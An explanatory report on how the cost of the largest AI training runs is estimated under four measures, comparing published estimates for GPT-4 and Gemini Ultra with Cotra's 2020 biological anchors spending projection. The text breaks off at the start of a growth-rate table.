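# What the largest AI training runs cost from 2023 to 2026, compared with the 2020 biological anchors projection

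## What the cost of a training run means

A training run is the computation that produces one released AI model. In the first stage, pre-training, software feeds a neural network very large amounts of text, images or other data, measures how badly the network predicts them, and adjusts its parameters (the network's internal numbers) to make the next prediction slightly better. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this in parallel for weeks or months. In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model further on worked examples, human judgements of its answers, and problems it must solve by trial and error (reinforcement learning). The term "training run" covers both stages but not the experiments and failed attempts that come before them.

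*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had forecast this cost in a 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". Cotra wanted to estimate when a developer could afford enough computation to train an AI system with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. As one input to that estimate, Cotra assumed that the most expensive run in the world would cost $1 billion in 2025.

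That number is hard to check against what happened because developers publish very few of their costs, and the outsiders who estimate them do not all count the same things. Depending on what they include, analysts can price the same run at $64 million or at $900 million without making a mistake.

### From FLOP to chip-hours

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations in it. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP per second is a different quantity, which measures how fast a chip works.

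Outsiders can estimate a training run's FLOP in two main ways, described in *Estimation*, part of the documentation for the research institute Epoch AI's model database. The first is to count the operations from the model's design. For a language model, the usual shortcut is 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Passing a token through the network takes about two FLOP per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The second is to calculate the total from how many chips ran, for how long, and how much of their capacity they used.

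Money comes in through the hardware. A chip-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, so 1,000 chips running for a day make 24,000 chip-hours, and it is chip-hours that developers pay for. The conversion is:

chip-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The peak comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. For Nvidia's H100, the most common chip in recent large clusters, it is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. The peak is higher with 8-bit numbers, so an estimator who doesn't know which format the developer chose may use the wrong peak.

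Utilisation is the share of that peak that a run achieves on useful work. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs. When the BigScience research collaboration trained BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, each A100 chip achieved 150 trillion FLOP per second against a peak of 312 trillion, or 48%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed only 15–35% for pre-training at two Chinese developers, because the H800 chip has the H100's peak speed but slower memory and slower links between chips. They assumed even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, where the chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts at each problem. Halving utilisation doubles the chip-hours a run needs, and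 therefore its cost.

Old estimates of the cost of training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, depend heavily on the assumed utilisation and price per chip-hour. The cloud company Lambda estimated $4.6 million, assuming 25% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated $1.1 million, assuming 35% utilisation and $0.52 per chip-hour. These differences account for nearly all of the fourfold gap between the estimates.

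### Why developers rarely publish a price

Denain and Wu note that companies rarely disclose how they divide their computing budgets, and Cottier and colleagues found very few models for which the developer had reported both the computing resources and the total cost. Commercial secrecy presumably explains much of this, but some of the missing figures are suppliers' prices. Nvidia publishes no suggested prices for its data-centre chips. Epoch AI pieced them together from press releases, news articles and expert estimates, and assumed that non-disclosure agreements cover what large customers actually pay. Google trains on TPUs, chips that it designs and has never sold, so they have no purchase price. Cloud companies post their hourly rates, but when Cottier and colleagues asked several of them for quotes, they found that the rates were negotiable, sometimes to well below the posted ones.

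Even a developer with full access to its own accounts has to decide how to calculate the cost of a training run. If it owns the chips, it will keep using them after the run ends, so it has to decide how much of their price to count toward this one model. The four measures below are different ways of making that decision.

### Four measures of cost

**Amortised cost** is the value that the hardware loses during the run, plus the electricity. Cottier and colleagues prefer this measure for the largest models, and Epoch AI uses it in its running dataset of model costs. The calculation begins with what it cost to acquire each chip in working order:

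acquisition cost per chip = chip price × 1.64 × 1.23

The factor of 1.64 is the average mark-up for the rest of the server (processors, memory, the links between neighbouring chips and the seller's margin) across three generations of Nvidia hardware. The factor of 1.23 covers the network that joins the servers into a cluster. Such networks are estimated to account for 19% of a cluster's total price, and 1 / (1 − 0.19) is about 1.23. TPUs have no chip price, so the estimate of roughly $5,000 each is the geometric mean of a guessed manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable Nvidia chip.

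By the time training starts, the chip is usually no longer new:

start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip / 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)

The 0.14 is a depreciation rate in orders of magnitude (powers of ten) per year. It comes from the historical pace at which new chips delivered more computation per dollar. The reasoning is that a chip loses value mainly because better ones come out, and hardly at all because it wears out, given that Nvidia covers failures under warranty. At this rate a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year and 52% after two. The run then bears its share of the decline:

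amortised hardware cost = start value per chip × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.14 × ln 10 is about 0.32, so a year of one chip's time costs about a third of its starting value. The formula draws a straight line where the true decline is a curve, which makes it slightly too high. For a run of a full year it charges 32% of the hardware's value where exact depreciation would charge 28%, and for shorter runs the gap is smaller. Electricity is separate:

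energy cost = price per kWh × rated power per chip × share of rated power drawn × data-centre overhead × chip-hours

Cottier and colleagues assume that Nvidia chips draw 75% of their rated power. They multiply this by 1.1 for the largest technology companies and 1.25 for others to account for cooling and power distribution. Their cost estimate leaves out the data-centre building, its staff, interest on loans and the cost of acquiring training data.

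**Rental cost** is far simpler to calculate, as chip-hours multiplied by the market price of renting the chip for an hour. That price includes energy, networking and the cloud company's profit, so it overstates the cost for a developer that owns its hardware, as Cottier, Rahman and colleagues point out in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024). Their rental estimates are on average about twice their amortised ones, even though they used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment, which they judged closest to what developers actually pay.

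**Acquisition cost** is the full purchase price of every chip in the cluster, with servers and networking, however briefly the run occupied it.

**Development cost** adds the cost of the experiments and failed attempts that led to the final run, and the pay of the research staff. Cottier and colleagues multiply the computation of the final run by a factor between 1.2 and 4, with a median of 2.2. In the 2024 figures, fine-tuning falls under this factor rather than the final run, so "the run" is defined slightly more narrowly than above. The evidence for the factor's range is thin. Meta's researchers wrote that their OPT-175B project had cost roughly twice its largest run, BLOOM's developers spent about 63% of their computation on smaller models, and the smaller versions of GPT-3 add at least 14% to the main run. Denain and Wu's newer figures from company accounts suggest a much larger share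 for everything besides final runs. To estimate staff pay, Cottier and colleagues combined the list of contributors on each model's paper with a median pay of $330,000 a year, including equity, and guessed that a typical contributor had given the project 20% of their time.

### One run priced four ways

A hypothetical training run uses 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at 40% utilisation. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the run needs 50 million chip-hours. A cluster of 20,000 chips would finish it in 2,500 hours, or about 104 days.

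Suppose the chips sell for $22,500 each, and servers and networking bring the total to about $45,000 per chip. Training starts a year after the chips became available, when each is worth $32,600. Fifty million chip-hours are about 5,700 chip-years, and 5,700 × $32,600 × 0.32 is roughly $60 million. For electricity, suppose each chip and its share of the server are rated at 1.3 kilowatts, in a large company's data centre that pays 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That adds $4 million.

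Epoch AI uses $2 per H100-hour as the going rental rate, within a range of $1.50 to $3. For the development cost, this report assumes the median factor of 2.2 and the equivalent of 200 full-time researchers and engineers for eighteen months.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost | $60 million of hardware value + $4 million of electricity | $64 million |
| Rental cost | 50 million chip-hours × $2 | $100 million |
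| Development cost | $64 million × 2.2 + 200 people × 1.5 years × $330,000 | $240 million |
| Acquisition cost | 20,000 chips × $45,000 | $900 million |

Every row describes the same run. The amortised and acquisition figures also use the same chip price, and they differ by a factor of 14 because the run used up only a small part of what the developer bought. Real cases look similar. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million amortised and that its hardware cost $800 million to acquire. The ratio depends mostly on how long the run lasts. If the run in the table had spread its 50 million chip-hours over 10,000 chips for seven months, the acquisition cost would have halved and the amortised cost would have stayed the same.

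The inputs in this example are invented, but for a real model an outsider has to guess several of them, and the errors multiply. Cottier and colleagues simulated the combined error and concluded with 90% confidence that the true amortised cost of a model trained on Nvidia-type chips is between 0.3 and 4 times their estimate. For the invented run, that is $19 million to $256 million. For TPUs the range is 0.2 to 5 times. Acquisition cost is more certain, to within a factor of two for Nvidia-type chips, because estimating it requires only the price and number of chips. Changing the depreciation rate to 0.10 or 0.18 shifted the estimates by only 10–15% on average. The chip price and especially the chip-hours are larger sources of error. Chip-hours are often calculated from a guess at the run's FLOP, and Epoch AI grades such guesses in its database as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31.

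Spending records from outside the study are available for two models. BLOOM's grant was €3 million for the whole project, and the final run used 37% of the project's energy, which suggests that the run cost about $1.2 million. Cottier and colleagues had estimated $0.8 million amortised and $2 million rented. For OPT-175B, Meta's training log gives 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, against estimates of $0.7 million amortised and $1.5 million rented. In both cases, the figure based on these records is higher than the amortised estimate. Two small runs from 2022 or earlier are limited evidence, but they are a reason to suspect that amortised estimates tend to be too low.

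### Which measure answers which question

The amortised figure is the right one for judging whether a model earned back its cost, because the chips go on to train or serve other models, and the rest of their price can be counted toward those models. The development cost also includes experiments and salaries, so it is the right figure for judging whether the whole project paid off.

Acquisition cost measures the barrier to entry, which is the capital a newcomer needs before training anything on this scale. A newcomer who rents may still need far more than the $100 million in the table. If the $2 rate is available only with a three-year contract, the newcomer must commit to 20,000 chips × 26,280 hours × $2, or $1.05 billion, which is more than the chips cost to buy.

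The comparison has to use the kind of cost that Cotra forecast. Cotra's figure covered only the computation for the final run, not researchers' time or earlier experiments, which rules out development cost. Acquisition cost doesn't fit either, because Cotra's model multiplies dollars by FLOP per dollar to get the size of a run, and that only works if the dollars pay for chip time. This leaves rental and amortised cost, and the evidence on which one Cotra meant is mixed.

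Rose Hadshar, who compared Cotra's inputs with those of other forecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute, quotes Cotra as basing the model's price on "the rental price of a V100 (~$1/hour)". The V100 was Nvidia's main data-centre chip before the A100. Cotra's prices for actual runs are consistent with that rate. In the 2020 report, Cotra guessed that the largest unpublished run of the time used 2 to 8 times as much computation as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, and cost $2–8 million, which works out at about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. A V100 rented at $1 an hour and running at 35% utilisation delivers 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. However, Epoch AI notes that Cotra assumed a two-year hardware lifetime when converting chip speeds into training FLOP, and spreading a purchase price over a lifetime gives an amortised cost.

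The two readings give nearly the same hourly price. Cotra added, in the remark that Hadshar quotes, that big companies pay a third to a half of the rental price, which would be 33 to 50 cents an hour. Epoch AI spread the V100's purchase price over two years and got 52 cents. So the closest match to the 2020 projection is the rental cost of the final run at the rate a very large customer would get. The amortised cost used by Cottier and colleagues is similar but tends to be lower, because chips lose value more slowly in their formula than a two-year life implies. The invented run would cost $128 million with its hardware written off over two years, $64 million by their formula and $100 million at the market rent. Choosing among these three can change a comparison with Cotra's $1 billion by a factor of two. Using an acquisition cost instead would raise the figure seven- to fourteen-fold, enough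 to make a run that fell far short of the projection look as if it had nearly reached it.

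## 2020: the spending path projected by the biological anchors model

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calls AI on the scale of the Industrial Revolution transformative AI (TAI). One half of the model is the requirement, the number of FLOP that a training run for such a system would need. Cotra estimated it by analogy with biological quantities, such as the computation in a human brain or in all animal brains over the course of evolution. The result is a probability distribution that shifts downward each year as algorithms improve. The other half is the largest run that a developer could pay for in that year:

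largest affordable run in FLOP = cost of the most expensive run × FLOP per dollar

The probability that TAI is affordable in a given year is the probability that the requirement falls below this number. The requirement is for training one model, so the relevant cost is that of a single run. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives a probability of about 8% by 2030 and 46% by 2050 with Cotra's best-guess inputs. The method assumes that computation is a key bottleneck to AI progress, an assumption that *Grokking Bioanchors*, Epoch AI's visual guide to the model, treats as central.

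Cotra posted *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), dated July 2020, on the forum LessWrong on 18 September. Cotra warned that the draft might well contain errors and asked readers not to circulate its key graphics widely. The last of its four parts contains the forecasts of spending and chip prices, along with replies to objections. Three spreadsheets accompany the forecasts, one each for a best guess, a conservative case and an aggressive case.

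### The reasoning for $1 billion

The $1 billion for 2025 is in 2020 dollars. In the passage that Hadshar quotes, Cotra wrote that reaching it would require spending to double "about once every 6 months". She thought this was consistent with the recent pace and with "the existing resources of AI companies such as Google". OpenAI had reported in 2018 that the largest runs were doubling about every three and a half months, so Cotra was assuming slower growth.

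The six-month doubling time fits a path that starts from AlphaStar, which cost about $1 million at Cotra's prices. Ten doublings in five years would raise that to about $1 billion. Starting from the unpublished run that Cotra guessed had already cost $2–8 million, spending would only have to double every seven to nine months to reach the same amount.

Cotra thought there was enough short-term excitement about deep learning for several companies to fund runs costing "a few hundred million dollars" while they had little to show beyond promising research results. That supports a figure somewhat below $1 billion, and reaching $1 billion depends on the growth trend continuing. Cotra also thought it "quite likely" that someone would complete a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020, and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021.

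All of these forecasts refer to when a run finishes, whether or not the public hears of it. Cotra expected a "non-trivial delay" between the first run of a given size and the first published one. Published estimates cover only the runs that outsiders know about, so they could fall below the projected path even if actual spending matched it.

### Growth after 2025

For the later years, Cotra worked back from 2040. She considered how much more money a company could raise if it had already paid for a $1 billion run and now had the prospect of training a transformative model. At the end of 2019, Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and Facebook and Amazon each held more than $50 billion. Such companies had market values of about ten times their cash, or close to $1 trillion. Cotra thought a company might borrow 10–50% of its market value for such a project, which would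 add $100–500 billion. She also expected these companies to grow as a share of the economy if AI kept improving.

On this reasoning, a company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a whole project by 2040. With salaries, data and smaller experiments included, a project might cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final run, so Cotra settled on $100 billion for the final run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years takes 6.6 doublings, or one every 2.3 years. Cotra rounded this to "about two years", and Epoch AI also gives 2 years as the best guess.

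Hadshar instead lists a doubling time of 2.5 years, and explains it as a 2-year doubling until 2040 followed by slower growth as spending nears its long-run limit. Cotra reviewed Hadshar's comparison and agreed that 2.5 years could represent the whole period from 2025 onwards. This figure is easily confused with the time the model assumes it takes for the price of computation to halve, which is also 2.5 years. The choice of doubling time makes little difference over the next few years, since a 2.5-year doubling gives $1.74 billion in 2027 and a 2-year doubling gives $2 billion.

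Epoch AI interprets the slowdown after 2025 as a return to a long-run rate close to that of hardware improvement. But in the passages Hadshar quotes, the 2-year figure comes from the estimate for 2040. The later part of the path is therefore more conditional than the $1 billion, because it depends on a company believing that a transformative model is within reach.

The model also caps the cost of a run at 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy. Based on United States GDP in 2021, that limit was $233 billion, so it does not affect the projected spending path before 2027.

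### The price of computation

Cotra's second input is price-performance, the number of training FLOP that a dollar buys. Her best guess was 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, with the price of computation halving every 2.5 years after that.

This was a compromise between two historical trends. Prices had fallen more slowly from 2008 to 2018 than in earlier decades. Cotra thought the recent trend was more informative, but the faster trend had lasted much longer, and she did not want to extrapolate ten years of data over a period several times as long. A technical adviser also told her that Nvidia's new A100 improved on the V100 by enough to suggest that price-performance was doubling every 2 to 2.5 years, rather than the roughly 3.5 years implied by the slower trend. She also expected a one-time gain of about sixfold within five to ten years, as manufacturers specialised their chips for deep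 learning. Reducing the overhead of moving data around could contribute a factor of about 3, and using 8-bit numbers a factor of about 2.

Cotra had little confidence in any of these projections. She considered the hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all the report's quantitative estimates, because she had not read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts or interviewed a hardware expert.

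She revised the input within two years. In the August 2022 update it rose to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, almost ten times the original. Hadshar quotes three reasons:

- The A100, released just after the report, delivered 2–3 times as much computation per dollar as the V100.
- The new price allowed for large companies' discount on the rental rate, a factor of 2–3.
- Utilisation had risen from about a third to perhaps a half.

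These multiply to a factor of between 6 and 14. At the revised price, $1 billion buys 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Anyone comparing a real run with "Cotra's forecast" in FLOP therefore has to say which year's forecast they mean. This report's projected path uses the 2020 value.

### The path from 2023 to 2027

From 2025 onwards, projected spending grows by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41, each year, and price-performance by 2^(1/2.5), or 1.32. The compute used in the largest run therefore grows by a factor of 1.87 each year, doubling about every 13 months. In 2025, the largest run costs $1 billion at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, for a total of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In 2026, it costs $1.41 billion at 5.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, for a total of 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

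The spreadsheet starts in 2025, so any figure for 2023 or 2024 is an interpolation. Doubling every six months does not fit both the $1 billion for 2025 and the run of at least $80 million that Cotra thought quite likely for 2021. Halving $1 billion for every six months before 2025 gives $250 million for 2024 and $63 million for 2023, but only $4 million for 2021. Doubling $80 million every six months from 2021 passes $1 billion before the end of 2023.

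Spending that grows at a steady rate from $80 million in 2021 to $1 billion in 2025 fits both of Cotra's dollar figures. It rises by a factor of 1.88 a year, reaching $280 million in 2023 and $530 million in 2024. The table uses these values, which are much less certain than those for later years. If Cotra meant that the $1 billion run would be finished by the start of 2025, the same method gives about $430 million by the end of 2023. Cotra expected faster growth before 2025 than after it, so the table does not extend the 2-year doubling backwards, which would give $500 million for 2023.

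The $80 million was probably too high. The most expensive publicly known system Epoch AI found up to mid-2022 was Google's Minerva, a language model for mathematics, at about $3.3 million. Epoch AI suspected this was an underestimate, but still thought it more than 60% likely that the true maximum was below $32 million. The interpolated values show what Cotra expected in 2020, and they start above what any known model had cost by mid-2022.

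Most estimates for recent runs are in nominal dollars, so the projected path must be adjusted for inflation. The US consumer price index for all urban consumers (CPI-U) averaged 258.8 in 2020, 304.7 in 2023, 313.7 in 2024 and about 322 in 2025. Dividing the later values by the 2020 value gives factors of 1.18, 1.21 and 1.24. For 2026 and 2027, the table uses an assumed inflation rate of 3% a year.

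| Year | Cost in 2020 dollars | Cost in that year's dollars | FLOP per 2020 dollar | Size of run in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (interpolated) | $280 million | $330 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024 (interpolated) | $530 million | $640 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2025 | $1.0 billion | $1.24 billion | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | $1.4 billion | $1.8 billion | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 7.5 × 10²⁶ |
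| 2027 | $2.0 billion | $2.6 billion | 7.0 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |

Inflation doesn't change the last column, as long as the cost and the price-performance are both in 2020 dollars. Multiplying the inflated cost by the 2020-dollar price-performance would overstate the 2025 run by 24%. The price-performance figures for 2023 and 2024 extend the 2.5-year halving in the price of compute backwards. Extending it to 2020 gives 1.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, reasonably close to the 1.3 × 10¹⁷ implied by Cotra's price for AlphaStar.

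### The conservative figure and the 2022 remark

Cotra's conservative forecast was that the most expensive run of 2025 would cost about $300 million in 2020 dollars, or $370 million in 2025 dollars. At the best-guess price-performance, that would buy 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If spending then doubled every two years, as in the best guess, the cost would reach $420 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027, both in 2020 dollars.

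The lower start has a limited effect on the projected date of TAI. The cost of the largest run doubles about every 13 months, so a developer starting from $300 million reaches any given level of spending about two years later than one starting from $1 billion. The difference matters more when comparing the forecast with real runs. A $400 million run in 2025 would be above the conservative figure but only a third of the best guess.

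In her August 2022 update, Cotra wrote that her best guess of a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" than when she wrote the report, after a market downturn that had hit technology companies especially hard. She also moved her median date for TAI from 2050 to 2040, because her other revisions, including much cheaper computation, outweighed the doubt about spending. Hadshar kept $1 billion as Cotra's spending input in the later comparison, and Astral Codex Ten's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged it "pretty close".

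## 2023: the first cost estimates, for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google announced Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, in December. According to Cottier and colleagues, their training runs were the two most expensive publicly announced by then. Neither company published a cost. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 also left out the model's size, the hardware and the amount of computation, citing competition and safety.

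Two linked projects produced most of the dollar figures that people quote for these models. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gave rental costs in April 2024. Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman of Epoch AI led the research behind those estimates, and in June they and their colleagues published amortised costs for the same runs. The two sets of figures differ by a factor of two for GPT-4 and six for Gemini Ultra.

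### What OpenAI disclosed and what leaked

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release, and named the people who had worked on it, 284 by Cottier and colleagues' count. Almost everything else known about the run comes from a leak. In July 2023, Patel and Wong, two analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, described the model's design and training in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, attributing their information only to "many sources". The report was for paying subscribers, but its details soon appeared on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin, and The Decoder summarised them in *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

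The fullest public version of the hardware figures is *GPT-4 Tokens*, an online repost of the leaked details. It puts the run at about 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32–36% utilisation. Utilisation was that low partly because of frequent failures, which forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. These numbers fit together. At the middle of each range:

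25,000 chips × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.34 × 95 days × 86,400 seconds = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The leaked design gives a similar total for training compute. According to The Decoder, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, most of them in 16 sub-networks ("experts") of about 111 billion each, and uses only two experts for any given token. OpenAI trained it on about 13 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per token for each parameter in use, so the two experts account for 6 × 222 billion × 13 trillion, or 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Adding the parameters that every token uses would bring this closer to 2.1 × 10²⁵.

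This agreement makes it unlikely that the leaked figures were carelessly invented, but it doesn't independently confirm them, because both calculations rely on the same leak. A little outside support comes from the programmer George Hotz, who had described GPT-4 a few weeks earlier as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, nearly the same total in a different layout. Soumith Chintala, one of the founders of the machine-learning library PyTorch, replied that he "might have heard the same". These accounts could come from two sources, or from one rumour that had reached several people.

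In June 2024, SemiAnalysis lowered its chip count by a fifth, to about 20,000 A100s, but kept the same FLOP and the same 90 to 100 days (Patel and Nishball, *100,000 H100 Clusters*, 2024). On these figures, utilisation must have been 40–44%. The lower count also reduces the run from about 57 million chip-hours to 46 million, and any cost calculated from chip-hours by 20%.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, calculated from the hardware and training time, and marks the estimate as low-precision. The estimate presumably relies on the same leak. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) still uses the same training time, 90 to 100 days, to calculate that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month.

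### The dollar figures for GPT-4

Cottier and colleagues' estimate of $40 million is an amortised cost, and their published inputs are enough to reconstruct it. An A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020. Multiplying by 1.66 for the rest of the server (their figure for this chip) and 1.23 for networking gives about $30,600. Training must have begun around May 2022, some 21 months after the first A100s reached buyers, and by then their depreciation formula leaves each chip worth about $17,400. Fifty-seven million chip-hours are 6,500 chip-years, so at a depreciation rate of 0.32 a year the hardware cost is 6,500 × $17,400 × 0.32, or about $36 million. Electricity adds roughly $3 million, if each chip and its share of the server are rated at 0.8 kilowatts and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The total of about $39 million rounds to the published figure. Of these inputs, only the chip-hours are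 specific to GPT-4, and they come from the leak.

The $800 million is the acquisition cost of the same cluster. At $30,600 each, 25,000 chips cost $766 million. The later count of 20,000 chips would lower that to about $610 million. The chip price is also on the high side, because Cottier and colleagues use the earliest price they can find, and the A100 had fallen to $12,500 by 2022. OpenAI probably never paid this sum, because it trained on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft supplied the capital, and OpenAI paid for chip time at a private rate.

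That makes rental cost a natural measure for GPT-4. The leaked estimate is $63 million, assuming $1 per A100-hour. Stanford HAI's is $78 million, or about $1.37 an hour over 57 million chip-hours. For each model, Stanford HAI's researchers looked for the three-year-commitment price that the developer's most likely cloud provider (Microsoft Azure for OpenAI) had published shortly before training would have started. The 2025 edition of the index gives $79 million, according to Visual Capitalist's *Charted*, probably because of an inflation adjustment.

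Stanford HAI's chart gives the cost of training GPT-4 as $78,352,034. The last six digits are meaningless, because choosing between two reasonable hourly prices changes the estimate by $15 million, and choosing between two chip counts changes it by about the same amount.

The leaked summary also gives a price of roughly $21 million for repeating the pre-training in mid-2023 on 8,192 H100s for about 55 days. This is a third of the original cost, but it is optimistic, because the H100s would need 56% utilisation to finish in that time with 16-bit numbers. They would need only 28% with 8-bit numbers, so whoever made the estimate may have assumed the faster format.

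The only figure from OpenAI itself comes from its chief executive, Sam Altman, who spoke at an MIT event in April 2023. TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reported that when someone asked him about speculation that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, he said it had cost more and did not elaborate. Stanford HAI quotes the remark as "over $100 million" in the same chapter that puts the cost at $78 million.

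Altman didn't say what the money covered. If he meant the whole project, the remark fits Cottier and colleagues' other results well. They estimate that hardware for all of GPT-4's development, including experiments, cost $90 million amortised, and staff pay would take the total well past $100 million. He could also have meant the final run alone, since writing off a $30,600 chip over two years costs $1.75 an hour, or $100 million for 57 million chip-hours, before electricity. He seems more likely to have meant the whole project, because a chief executive asked what a model cost would probably think of the project's budget. Either way, the remark doesn't refute the lower estimates, because Cottier and colleagues' 90% range for GPT-4's amortised cost is $12 million to $160 million.

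### Gemini Ultra at $30 million and at $191 million

There is less public evidence for Gemini Ultra. Google disclosed that it trained the model on its own TPUs and listed 941 contributors, but it did not publish how many chips it used, how long training took or the total FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP combines the information it could find about the hardware with an inference from the model's test scores.

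The inference works because models trained with more computation tend to score higher on standard tests. For each test, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models whose training computation it knows. It then finds the computation that would match the unknown model's score, and takes the median across tests. Epoch AI checked the method by hiding the known value for one model at a time and estimating it. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the method estimated 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP against a true 3.8 × 10²⁵, but for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 the estimate was more than four times the true value. Epoch AI also marks the Gemini figure as low-precision.

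Google used the TPU v4, which has about 28% of the H100's peak speed. At an assumed 40% utilisation, 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 125 million chip-hours. The chip-hour figure is uncertain, but both cost estimates multiply the same chip-hours by an hourly price, so this uncertainty can't explain the gap between them. Stanford HAI's $191 million implies a price of about $1.50 per chip-hour, and Cottier and colleagues' $30 million implies about 24 cents.

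| Model | Estimate | Measure | Implied price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $40 million | Amortised cost | $0.70 |
| GPT-4 | $63 million | Rental cost, leaked | $1.00 (stated) |
| GPT-4 | $78 million | Rental cost, Stanford HAI | $1.37 |
| GPT-4 | $800 million | Acquisition cost | |
| GPT-4 | More than $100 million | Altman's remark, measure unknown | |
| Gemini Ultra | $30 million | Amortised cost | $0.24 |
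| Gemini Ultra | $191 million | Rental cost, Stanford HAI | $1.50 |

The $1.50 is based on what Google charged cloud customers for a TPU on a three-year contract. The 24 cents is based on what a TPU costs Google to produce, which Cottier and colleagues estimated from two rough calculations.

The low estimate for the TPU v4 starts from an estimated manufacturing cost of $8,665 per chip for an H100 cluster. Scaling this down to the TPU v4's speed, adjusting for its earlier date and removing the server's share leaves $2,203 for the chip. This doesn't account for Google's research and development, its smaller production volumes or the expense of designing the chip jointly with Broadcom. The high estimate, $12,119, is what the TPU would have sold for if Google had priced it like an Nvidia chip of the same speed. It includes a profit margin that Google doesn't pay itself. The estimate used, $5,176,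 is the geometric mean of the two.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how the gap arises. If each chip costs $5,176 and is two years old when training starts, the hardware costs $25 million and electricity perhaps $3 million, which together are close to the published $30 million.

- Pricing the chip at $12,119, as if Nvidia had sold it, raises the total to about $62 million.
- Treating the two-year-old chips as new raises it to about $115 million.
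- The remaining factor of 1.7, up to $191 million, is what cloud customers pay on top, including Google's profit, the buildings and the time when chips stand idle.

The price of the chip is the largest of the three steps and the least certain. It explains why the gap is wider for Gemini Ultra than for GPT-4. An A100's purchase price includes Nvidia's margin, so both of GPT-4's estimates include it. Google makes its own chips, so the equivalent margin appears only in the rental estimate. If the production cost were the low figure of $2,203, the amortised cost would be about $14 million, and the two estimates would differ by a factor of 14.

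The right figure depends on what Google would otherwise have done with the chips. If the chips would have stood idle or run other internal work, the run cost Google closer to $30 million. If Google could have rented them all out, the run cost it closer to $191 million. An outside company training the same model on TPUs would have had to pay the rental price, minus any discount it could negotiate.

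Which model cost more also depends on the choice between amortised and rental estimates. GPT-4 cost more by the amortised estimates, but Gemini Ultra cost 2.4 times as much as GPT-4 by the rental estimates, which matches the ratio of their FLOP. The amortised ranking is weak because GPT-4's range overlaps almost all of Gemini Ultra's 90% range of $6 million to $150 million.

### How fast costs grew

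The growth rate calculated from these estimates can still be fairly reliable, even though each estimate is this uncertain. If Cottier and colleagues' method underestimates every model's cost by half, the growth rate is unaffected.

The study started with a database of 796 notable AI models. Of these, 276 appeared between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training computation. The main analysis uses 41 that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive models when released. The study also used 142 price records for 24 types of chip, 52 for purchase and 90 for rental. It then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost against release date.

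| Measure | Models | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
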